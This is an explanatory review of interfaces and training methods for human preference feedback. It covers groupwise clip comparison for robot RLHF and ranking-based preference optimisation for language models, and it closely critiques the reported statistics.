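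After 20 labels, classifiers trained on examples people chose were 96% accurate at telling two digits apart, compared with 85% for active learning. With all ten digits, the figures were 42% and 35%. The algorithms had a "cold start" problem because, until they had some labels, they had little basis for choosing examples. At first they did worse than random selection, and in a longer run they overtook it only after about 50 labels. People could see the clusters on the map from the beginning and pick examples from each.

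In another part of the study, participants had five minutes to label as many images as they could. With a lasso, they labelled about 450 on average, and even the slowest lasso user labelled far more images than anyone using the other tools. Yet active learning produced more accurate classifiers from fewer labels. Lasso users spent much of their time selecting and checking near-identical images, and many did not get to all ten digits. This is the clearest evidence from real people that many similar labels can be less useful than a few varied ones.

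In *Interactive visual labelling versus active learning*, Chegini, Bernard and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with nine people, who each chose 30 items, one at a time, from digits and from economic data about countries. People's choices again led to more accurate classifiers than active learning, and a t-SNE map worked better than two other kinds of chart. On the digits, active learning was catching up by the end. It would be sensible to let people choose at the start and have an algorithm suggest more of the items later.

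Across the two studies, only the five-minute task tested whether people would judge their chosen items correctly, because they assigned the labels themselves. Each digit had a correct label that people could see at a glance, but someone training a robot has no such label to rely on and must decide which behaviour is better.

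## How does interactive groupwise comparison work, and how much does it help?

A person training a robot has no list of correct answers to consult, so a good feedback tool should help them see what the agent can do and decide which behaviours are better. Kompatscher and colleagues built such a tool around the 2017 training loop. The person looks over a chart of recent clips, chooses two groups and says which group comes closer to the behaviour they want, instead of comparing one pair after another picked by the program.

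Each clip lasts one second, or 30 frames. Longer clips would give the reward model more information but would be harder to judge.

### A tree of clips

Early in training, a person may want to separate every fall from everything else, and later a good hop from a slightly better one. The tool therefore needs groups of many sizes, which it gets from agglomerative hierarchical clustering. This method starts with each clip in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The tool measures similarity with dynamic time warping, as interactive reward tuning does.

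Suppose four clips show a robot standing, swaying, lying still and twitching on the ground. Standing and swaying are 1 apart, lying and twitching are 2 apart, and all other distances are 8. The program merges standing with swaying, then lying with twitching, then the two pairs. These merges form a tree, with small groups of nearly identical clips near the bottom and larger, looser groups higher up. For 200 clips there are 199 merges, so the person has 199 groups to choose from.

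A t-SNE map doesn't mark groups, so the person has to decide where each cluster ends, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. In the test mentioned earlier, the tree's groups also matched the true reward better than clusters found on t-SNE maps. Over the same ten runs, they matched it better (p = 0.0001) than clusters found on maps from principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which they vary most.

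This result supports building the groups from the full distances, because a flat map loses some of that information. But it comes from only one task, and an algorithm drew the clusters on the maps. A person who watches some clips before drawing a loop might do better. Shi later wrote that the tool clusters behaviours with a t-SNE embedding, but in the paper t-SNE is one of the rejected alternatives.

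### The chart and the two groups

The chart, called the exploration view, draws the tree as a set of rings. The innermost ring holds individual clips, and each ring further out holds larger groups. Curved lines across the empty middle connect clips to each other. Coloured lines mark pairs the person has already compared, with a gradient running from the preferred clip to the other. Grey lines mark comparisons the program suggests. The program bundles lines that run in similar directions to reduce clutter.

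Kompatscher and colleagues chose this layout mainly because it leaves room for the lines. A treemap, which nests rectangles inside each other, uses space well, but its groups lie on top of one another and the lines would cover them. An ordinary tree diagram grows mostly in one direction and wastes space. An icicle plot shows the same layers as the rings but in straight rows, so lines between clips in the same row tend to overlap.

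Clicking a segment in an outer ring selects every clip under it, and clicking a single clip adds or removes it. The comparison view shows the selected clips as videos in two side-by-side groups. Before deciding, the person can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group. Otherwise, a poor clip in the winning group would produce wrong labels. The program turns the verdict into as many labelled pairs as there are clips in the larger group. The person can then pick the next two groups or ask for a suggestion.

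The tool never shows the model's predicted rewards, because Kompatscher and colleagues did not want to influence the person's choice. For example, if the model had wrongly learned to rate a dive forward highly, a high number beside the clip might persuade someone to agree with the rating, and the mistake would go back into the training data. The drawback is that the person can't look for clips that the model rates wrongly. They see only where the model is uncertain, so they can't use that information to find errors it makes with high confidence.

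### Which groups to suggest

Suggestions are meant to add variety. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to walk. At first, most clips show it falling. If the person only says that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. The reward model also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still, to recognise partial progress.

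The program finds such comparisons by looking for disagreement among three reward networks, as the 2017 loop did. Suppose the networks predict that one clip will score 2, 0 and 1 points higher than another. The average is 1, and the variance, the average squared distance from it, is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. If all three had predicted 1, the variance would be 0, and the answer would probably add little information.

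For two groups, the program combines these variances into a score:

s = v_inter / (r · v_intra + ε).

Here v_inter is the average variance over all pairs with one clip from each group, and v_intra is the average variance over pairs from the same group. The size ratio r is the number of clips in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means the networks' predictions differ about which group is better but are similar about how the clips within each group compare. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

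| Groups | Sizes | v_inter | v_intra | r | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawling and lying still | 4 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| The same variances, unequal sizes | 8 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Two mixed groups | 4 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two sets of near-identical clips | 4 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

In the published paper, Kompatscher and colleagues call the penalty for unequal group sizes slight, but this formula cuts the score to a quarter when one group is four times as large as the other. The last row shows a more serious problem. All three networks give near-identical clips almost the same reward, so v_intra is close to zero and the score is high even though the networks barely disagree about the two groups. A person who followed such a suggestion would produce four labels that give nearly the same information. Kompatscher and colleagues do not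 discuss how often this happens.

### Standing up, the splits and a double backflip

Kompatscher and colleagues used the tool themselves on three simulated robots to show that it can teach behaviours for which nobody has written a reward.

| Robot | Behaviour learned | Preferences | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Standing up and sitting | 601 | about 35 min |
| Walker | The splits | 616 | 40 min |
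| Hopper | A double backflip | 1,032 | 34 min |

In the interactive reward tuning example, the walker also learned the splits, but someone first had to define four features, such as the angle between the thighs. Here the reward model learned only from the clips and the preferences.

Christiano and colleagues' Hopper learned to do single backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour. Those were 900 separate judgements, while the 1,032 preferences for the double backflip are pairs derived from verdicts on groups. If the larger group had four clips on average, the researchers gave about 258 verdicts, one every eight seconds. They also knew the tool well, and nobody tried to teach the double backflip with ordinary pairs. The three cases therefore show that the method can work, but not that it needs less effort than pairwise comparison.

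### Six simulated tasks

For a controlled comparison, Kompatscher and colleagues ran three kinds of simulated user on six tasks, with five training runs for each combination. All three users judged clips by the true reward plus random noise, but they differed in what they compared:

- **Pairwise user:** judges the single pairs on which the reward networks disagree most.
- **Suggestion follower:** judges the two groups with the highest suggestion score, with at most eight clips in each.
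- **Explorer:** picks its own groups by their true average returns, so that its comparisons are spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best.

The explorer simulates a person using the chart. The two users who judged groups preferred the group with the higher average reward and skipped the comparison if the groups' rewards overlapped too much. The table shows the average true reward of the final policies after 400 comparisons, with the standard deviation over the five runs. Higher is better in every row, including Reacher, where all rewards are negative.

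| Task | Pairwise user | Explorer | Suggestion follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 2,053 ± 443 | 1,754 ± 851 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,269 ± 1,583 | 1,372 ± 799 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 603 ± 642 | 118 ± 268 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −202 ± 49 | −239 ± 78 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,259 ± 261 | 18,363 ± 263 |
| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 770 ± 31 | 712 ± 23 |

The explorer beat the pairwise user on all six tasks, but by only about 1% on GridWorld and MountainCar. The clearest gain is on Hopper, where a t-test on the figures in the table gives p ≈ 0.02, without correcting for testing six tasks. On HalfCheetah and Walker, the explorer's standard deviation is larger than its average. Some runs must have gone very well and others badly, so five runs are too few to give much idea of what a typical user could expect. The training curves also differ from the final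 scores. On HalfCheetah, the explorer's average peaked before one million training steps, while the suggestion follower needed six million to overtake it.

Both users who judged groups made slightly fewer wrong judgements than the pairwise user, partly because averaging over several clips cancels some of the noise. The skipping rule probably helped too, because it removes the overlapping groups that produce the most wrong labels. A real person can also skip a comparison, but has to notice the overlap first.

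### Reading the 69% figure

The paper's abstract and its project page, *Interactive RLHF*, both give the main result as a 69.34% increase in reward. In the table, gains in raw reward range from 1% on GridWorld to 555% on Walker, with 68% on Hopper, and percentages mean little for Reacher because its rewards are negative. These results don't fit the obvious reading of the 69.34% figure, which is that agents earned 1.69 times as much reward.

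Because the tasks use different scales, Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the final rewards so that the middle half of the scores ran from 0 to 1. They reported that the explorer gained 69.34% over the pairwise user and 28.04% over the suggestion follower, and that the suggestion follower gained 41.3% over the pairwise user. These percentages appear to be differences between rescaled scores, since 69.34 − 41.3 = 28.04. If they were ratios, the explorer's gain over the suggestion follower would be 1.6934/1.413 − 1, or about 20%.

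The 69.34% is almost certainly a lead of 0.69 on the rescaled score, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. The significance test also supports this reading. With 30 runs per method, a difference of 0.6934 and the reported t-value of 2.684 imply a standard deviation of about 1, which is plausible on a scale where the middle half of the scores spans one unit. If scores were normally distributed, a run with the explorer would beat a run with the pairwise user about seven times in ten.

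That is still a sizeable improvement, and it is statistically significant (p = 0.009). The other two differences are not significant (p = 0.11 for the suggestion follower's lead over the pairwise user, and p = 0.26 for the explorer's lead over the suggestion follower). The main simulation therefore shows that combining exploration with groupwise judgments beat the standard method, but not which of the two caused the improvement.

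### More labels or better choices?

Judging groups produced more preferences than judging pairs. With the same budget of 400 comparisons, the pairwise user gave 400 preferences, the explorer 690 and the suggestion follower 1,209. The explorer gave fewer than the suggestion follower because it often picked groups of similar quality and then had to skip them. The explorer's count varied so much between runs that its difference from 400 is not significant (p = 0.31).

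To remove this advantage, Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same limit on preferences for every user.

| Simulated user | Rescaled reward with equal numbers of preferences | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise user | 0.582 | 0.780 |
| Suggestion follower | −0.003 | 1.238 |
| Explorer | 0.920 | 0.650 |

With labels limited, the suggestion follower did significantly worse than the pairwise user, so its better average in the main simulation probably came from having more labels. This limit disadvantages anyone who judges groups. If it was 400, for example, someone judging groups of eight would reach it after 50 verdicts. The suggestions may also have been poor. The score can favour near-identical clips, and Christiano and colleagues had already found that choosing questions by disagreement sometimes does worse than choosing them at random.

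The explorer's lead over the pairwise user shrank from 0.69 to 0.34 and was no longer significant (p = 0.078). If the two scales are comparable, about half of the original gain depended on having more labels. But the explorer did far better than the suggestion follower (p = 0.0008), although both judged groups and gave the same number of preferences, so the choice of what to compare made a large difference.

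However, the explorer made that choice using the true reward, which no real user has as a number. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated user the same help, with clusters evenly spaced by true reward. The assumption is not absurd, since a person can see roughly how good a clip is, but only after watching it. Watching 200 one-second clips one after another takes 200 seconds, whereas the explorer had the value of every clip without any viewing.

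The experiment also lacks a simulated user who has the same knowledge but picks single pairs to compare. Such a user could compare the worst clips with slightly better ones, then work up through the whole range as the explorer does, and might do equally well. The simulation therefore supports letting a well-informed user choose the questions, but it doesn't show whether those questions should be about groups.

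Neither simulation holds effort constant. Comparing two groups of eight clips requires watching 16 clips, but the main simulation counts it as one comparison, the same as comparing two single clips. Only a study with people can show how much someone achieves in a given amount of time.

### Ten experts with both tools

Kompatscher and colleagues recruited ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year, eight of whom already knew RLHF. Each participant trained Hopper once with the new tool and once with a standard pairwise tool, and the researchers varied the order. After half an hour of practice, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool. Between rounds, the models trained for about two minutes and produced new clips.

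The instructions were almost word for word those that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors for Hopper. The researchers also asked participants to follow the new tool's suggestions two-thirds of the time when using it, and they roughly did, finding about a third of their comparisons by exploring.

| | Pairwise tool | Interactive groupwise tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences from all ten participants | 2,039 | 3,807 |
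| Preferences that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained policies | 648 | 1,043 |

The first row gives the paper's figure of 86.7% more preferences. Nine of the ten participants produced more with the new tool, and a paired t-test on their individual totals gives p ≈ 0.001, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the increase is less certain, because one participant produced 4% fewer preferences and another 189% more. Leaving out the latter would lower the overall increase to 75%. An earlier version of the work, the master's thesis *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports an increase of 71.2%.

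The count also includes every pair the program derived from a verdict. With the pairwise tool, participants gave about 204 answers each, one every six seconds. With the new tool, they produced about 381 preferences each. If the larger group had four clips on average, these came from about 95 verdicts, one every 13 seconds. People may therefore have made fewer judgements with the new tool, each producing several preferences. The 86.7% increase in preferences does not mean the reward model learned 86.7% more about what people wanted.

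The lower error rate is encouraging, because Kompatscher and colleagues had thought outliers within a group might make the labels worse. But they report no significance test for the two-percentage-point difference. Participants could also choose some of their own comparisons with the new tool, and may have chosen easier ones. Comparing a group of upright robots with a group of fallen ones, for example, produces several correct labels that the model learns little from. Kompatscher and colleagues call for research into when groups reduce errors and when they might increase them.

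The best measure of the feedback is what the agents learned from it. On average, policies trained with the new tool earned 60.9% more true reward, a relative increase. The four best policies all came from the new tool, including one with a reward above 2,500. But Kompatscher and colleagues say ten participants are too few to claim statistical significance. The new tool led to the better policy for seven of the ten. If the two tools were equally good, the new one would still win for at least seven of ten participants by chance in 17% of such studies.

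The research centre FCAI's news release, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, slightly misstates this result. It says the simulated robots performed "up to 60% better", but 60.9% is the average difference, not the largest. The release does mention that the number of participants was limited.

Some participants gave more preferences with the new tool than with the pairwise tool but ended up with a worse agent. Kompatscher and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and effort. The participant whose agent scored highest with the new tool also had the second-best agent with the pairwise tool, which fits that explanation. Chance in training could also explain it, since even simulated users who followed fixed rules got very different results from one run to the next.

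### Useful but harder to use

On five-point scales, participants rated the new tool higher for efficiency and usefulness, and the pairwise tool higher for ease of use. All ten liked the information the new tool provided, and nine felt it gave them more control. Several mentioned the overview and the record of their earlier choices. Seven were negative about the information in the pairwise tool, and the other three were neutral.

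The participant with the best agent found the new tool "more cognitively demanding", though it allowed more comparisons at once and a better choice of videos. Another said comparing clips this way took several rounds to get used to. The one person who found the new tool inefficient preferred the pairwise tool because it offered only three options. The participants work with reinforcement learning and had just had half an hour of practice, so a doctor or game designer might find the tool even harder.

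Participants rated the tool as a whole. None of them used the chart to pick single pairs or judged groups without the chart, so the study can't separate the value of the overview from the value of group verdicts. The request to follow suggestions two-thirds of the time also makes the results harder to interpret. In the simulation with equal numbers of preferences, suggested groups improved the reward model less than single pairs did. If the same is true for people, participants might have done better with more freedom. Or they might have spent the time searching the chart, and nobody knows how often they would have used the suggestions without the request.

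### Room for about 200 clips

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend sampling fewer than 200 behaviours per round. At 200, each clip has 1.8 degrees of the innermost ring, and at 1,000 it would have about a third of a degree. They also recommend well-trained, attentive users, because a single comparison between groups can produce many labels. Someone who hurriedly prefers one group of eight to another can add eight wrong labels with one click.

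Another weakness is that the chart's segments show how clips are grouped but not what happens in them, so the person has to select a group to find out what it contains. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest marking a few representative clips in each group. One participant proposed showing a preview when the mouse passes over a clip. Either change would make exploring take less effort, which matters because the simulated explorer had that information without any effort.

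Kompatscher and colleagues also doubt that the design would scale to large language models, where two behaviours can differ in thousands of dimensions. The program reduces any two clips to a single distance, so more dimensions would not in themselves crowd the chart. But the groups are only useful if items that are close together also tend to be similar in quality. For the robot, the researchers could check this against a known reward. They did not test it on text, where changing one word can make a correct answer wrong.

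## How are several answers compared at once when language models are trained?

Language-model researchers often use "group" differently from Kompatscher and colleagues, in whose tool a person chooses the better of two groups of robot behaviours. In a K-wise ranking, a person orders K answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and so compares the members of a single group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, a group is a batch of answers scored by a program, and no person compares them.

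In GRPO, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a fixed rule gives each answer i a score rᵢ. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, give the formula that turns these scores into "advantages":

aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of the scores + ε),

where ε is again a tiny constant. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

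The two procedures that do involve a person both end in pairs, as Shi notes in a comparison of six feedback interfaces.

### From the best of four to a ranking of nine

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts written by GPT-2, an early language model. People had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, before judging any answer, so showing four answers made better use of that reading. The researchers had also tried asking for numerical scores, but people found it hard to score consistently.

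With 5,000 of these choices, they trained a model to continue stories in a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People preferred its summaries to ones written by humans, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some of the hired labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, which would have trained the model to copy.

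The judges also often disagreed. The researchers picked the same text about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on only 38% of choices about positive tone and 46% of choices about summaries.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) switched from having people choose an answer to having them rank several. They were building InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors rated answers on a seven-point scale and then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

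A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, one pass through the data could adjust the reward model eight times for the same answer, and the model overfitted. Kompatscher and colleagues suspected that their model had also overfitted when they labelled every pair from two groups.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking together as a single training example. The reward model scores each of the nine answers once, and the program works out all 36 differences from those nine scores. It then averages the Bradley–Terry penalties:

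loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w is the higher-ranked answer in a pair, y_l is the lower-ranked one, and σ is the logistic function that turns a difference into a probability. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four. The model stopped overfitting and predicted new comparisons much better. The change also saved computation, since the model ran nine times per ranking instead of at least 36.

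The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of other people's. The models were therefore about as good at predicting a contractor's choice as another contractor was. A model could do better by always predicting the majority's choice. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each person sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so such a model would be right equally often.

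People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was made from, 85% of the time. That figure reflects the whole training procedure, including training on answers that contractors wrote, so it doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

### What a ranking is worth

Nine answers can be put in 362,880 orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, avoids treating the pairs as independent. It describes a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on:

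P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + … + exp(r_K)),

where r₁ is the reward of the top answer and r_K that of the bottom one. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that the person picks A first is 67%, and the chance that they then pick B over C is 73%, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. Ziegler and colleagues' choice of the best of four uses only the first factor in this product.

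Splitting the same ranking into pairs gives three Bradley–Terry probabilities: 73% for A over B, 88% for A over C and 73% for B over C. Their product is 47%, which is close to 49%, but this calculation also assigns 13% of the probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare the two ways of learning from rankings. They assume that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a language model, the features could be the values that feed into its last layer. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows, so InstructGPT's approach is sound. But with enough data, fitting whole rankings gives estimates with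 less random error.

This advantage is easy to calculate when all the answers are equally good. The last two columns of the table below give the number of separate pairwise judgements, on random pairs of the same answers, needed to measure the rewards as precisely as one ranking does.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Most information | Worth in separate pairs, fitted whole | Worth in separate pairs, split up |
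| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but is worth only about as much as 12 pairs compared separately. It still saves reading, because the person reads nine answers instead of 24. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses only about an eighth of its value, so most of the benefit comes from asking for rankings rather than from keeping them whole.

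Zhu and colleagues also prove that a converging reward estimate does not guarantee a good policy. They construct cases in which a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount on average, however much data there is. This happens because the estimated rewards of answers that rarely appear in the data can be far too high. A pessimistic method, which lowers the estimated rewards of answers that the data cover poorly, avoids this problem if the data cover the good answers well enough. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar in practice by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.

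### Rankings without a reward model

Recent work on rankings mostly builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It uses the reward

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The reward is high if training has made answer y much more likely. The constant β, which is unrelated to the β for a person's reliability, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

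DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) replaces that formula with models of how people choose the best few options from a set. One is the Plackett–Luce model, stopped after the first k choices. In the other, Mallows-RMJ, the chance of picking an answer falls by a constant factor for every better answer in the set, no matter how much better those answers are. With a factor of 0.5 and three answers, the chances are 57%, 29% and 14%. These chances jump when two answers swap ranks, and Tang and Feng smooth the jumps for training. A judgement that strongly contradicts the current rewards then has little effect, as with Soft-TAC.

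For each of about 64,000 prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them to produce the rankings. After training, other language models judged how often the new model's answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4. The table gives these win rates in percent for two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
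| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, all pairs from a top-two ranking | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | not reported |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

On AlpacaEval, training on the top two of five answers with Mallows-RMJ beats DPO by 13 points. Adjusting for length cuts the lead to less than one point, which suggests that the judge was mostly rewarding longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the lead disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. About two-thirds of the 13 points also appear when Mallows-RMJ is trained on single pairs, so that part of the gain comes from the choice model, not the rankings.

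Using the full ranking of all five answers did not help either. It gave 51.1% on AlpacaEval, slightly below the 53.0% for the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places add noise because they are harder to tell apart.

Splitting rankings into all their pairs did worse than plain DPO on every reported measure. It also took 11.5 hours of training, compared with 1.5 for DPO and 3.5 for the ranking methods. A top-two ranking of five answers contains seven pairs, so treating each pair as a separate example makes the dataset seven times as large. The worse results may reflect the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues avoided by keeping the pairs together, although Tang and Feng did not test that explanation.

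### Good sets against bad sets

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) divides the answers to each prompt into a good set and a bad set, with no order inside either. This is closer to Kompatscher and colleagues' groupwise comparison, but again no person judges the answers. In the main experiments, a reward model scored answers from several language models, and the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring answers formed the two sets (four and four for the largest model). In a second experiment, the model being trained answered maths problems, and a rule sorted its answers by whether the final result was correct.

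Leng and colleagues compared four ways of training on the sets. One averages the DPO penalty over every pair that takes one answer from each set, and another compares the sets' average rewards, as Wang and colleagues did. The table compares all four with DPO on one random pair per prompt. Scores are averages over tests of maths, reasoning, coding and instruction following, except in the last row, which covers only maths.

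| Model | DPO, one pair | Four methods using sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.8 | 31.8 to 32.8 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 48.5 | 50.9 to 52.0 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | 56.5 | 57.5 to 59.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, answers sorted by correctness | 45.7 | 46.6 to 47.6 |

Leng and colleagues write that sets of answers consistently beat single pairs, but on the smallest model in their main experiments, none of the four methods had a higher average than DPO. The lead over DPO also shrank when DPO used the best and worst answers instead of a random pair. On the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to eight, and increasing it to 16 added little.

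The gain arises mostly because averaging over all pairs pushes the model in the same direction, on average, as training on random pairs, but with less variation from one step to the next. The all-pairs method did about as well as the other three here, but it did badly in Tang and Feng's experiment. One likely reason is that Leng and colleagues average the penalties within each prompt, as InstructGPT did, so a prompt with 64 pairs counts no more than any other.

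In these experiments, training also needed an extra term that directly raises the probability of the good answers. Preference penalties depend only on the gap between good and bad answers, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. Without the extra term, several runs improved at first and then collapsed.

Large sets are also hard to fit in memory, because each answer's adjustment depends on the scores of all the others. Leng and colleagues therefore go through the answers twice. The first pass calculates how strongly to push each answer up or down, and the second adjusts each answer separately. This gives the same result as handling the whole set at once, but memory use hardly grows with the size of the set.

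### Weighting every place in a ranking

Haldar and colleagues use the full order, but they turn it into two overlapping distributions of answers, one preferred and one less preferred. An answer's place determines how much it contributes to each. With five answers, their formula gives these shares:

| Place | Share of preferred distribution | Share of less preferred distribution | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
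| 1 | 40% | 0% | +40 |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | +26 |
| 3 | 20% | 13% | +7 |
| 4 | 10% | 29% | −19 |
| 5 | 0% | 54% | −54 |

Training then teaches the model to tell the two distributions apart. In one version, which uses a measure called total variation, the values in the last column determine how strongly training pushes each answer up or down. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with ideal data and a flexible enough model, the learned reward is never higher for a worse answer than for a better one.

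Haldar and colleagues also used Skywork-Reward-V2 to rank answers, this time from models of different strengths. For 12% of the prompts, at least two answers had the same score, partly because the reward model ran at low numerical precision. The researchers removed every prompt where any two answers scored less than 0.5 points apart, including ties, which left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts. Before this filtering, the smallest model's answer came last 80% of the time. The rankings were therefore much clearer than those a person would produce for five similar answers.

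The main test was whether the trained model's probabilities ranked five new answers in the same order as the reward model did. The table gives the rank correlation for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with every method trained for the same number of steps.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.031 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce on whole rankings | 0.113 | 0.453 |
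| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL, another version of the method | 0.165 | 0.483 |

Training on whole rankings instead of pairs helped only a little when the rest of the method stayed close to DPO, and changing how training uses the rankings helped more. An AI judge also favored the new method when it compared trained models with the untrained model. The total-variation version won 55% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 95% for a 3-billion one, while Plackett–Luce won 49% and 69%. These win rates are not adjusted for length, which made a large difference in Tang and Feng's results.

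### Where people still come in

The next table summarises where each method's judgements came from and what happens to ties.

| Work | Source of judgements | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Encouraged when people rank, dropped in training |
| Tang and Feng | Reward model | No place for them in the choice models |
| Leng and colleagues | Reward model or a check of the final result | Answers in the same set have no order |
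| Haldar and colleagues | Reward model | Prompts with ties or narrow gaps removed |

When a contractor marks two answers as equally good, dropping the tie discards useful information, because the reward model isn't trained to give them similar scores.

Cycles cannot occur within one ranking, or among answers scored by a single reward model. Haldar and colleagues rule them out by assuming that one utility function determines the order for each prompt. But cycles can appear when researchers combine several people's rankings. If three people rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to these rankings gives all three answers the same reward, which hides the disagreement.

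The three recent training methods used no new human rankings, and their main evaluations relied on benchmarks and AI judges. Human judgement enters indirectly, through the reward model's preference data, which its developers describe as the joint work of people and AI. Even so, Haldar and colleagues write that current methods work mostly from pairs that people have labelled, and Shi writes that alignment still fundamentally depends on human feedback. These general descriptions of the field don't show how many human comparisons the leading laboratories still collect.

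A rule can replace human judges when an answer is easy to check, as with the maths problems. For open-ended requests, someone still has to decide what counts as better. InstructGPT's contractors followed written instructions to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They could therefore rank a helpful answer with a factual error above an accurate but less helpful one in training, and below it in the final evaluation.

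## How can an interface help people compare long texts?

Reading 200 answers of 150 words each takes about two hours at 250 words per minute, far longer than watching 200 one-second clips. So a dot on a map, or a segment of the ring chart in interactive groupwise comparison, hides much more when it stands for a text than when it stands for a clip. The ring chart also gets crowded beyond about 200 items.

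A robot's clips all show attempts at the same task, but in preference data for language models, each prompt has its own answers, often only two. Nobody needs to compare an answer about flowers with one about tax, so a map of all the answers would mostly show useless comparisons. An overview makes more sense when there are many answers to the same prompt or to similar ones.

### Fifty answers on one screen

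Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built such an overview, but showed the full text of the answers instead of dots. They first interviewed eight people who worked with language models, including doctors, artists and company founders. All eight read outputs by hand because they could not tell from automatic scores what worked for their purpose.

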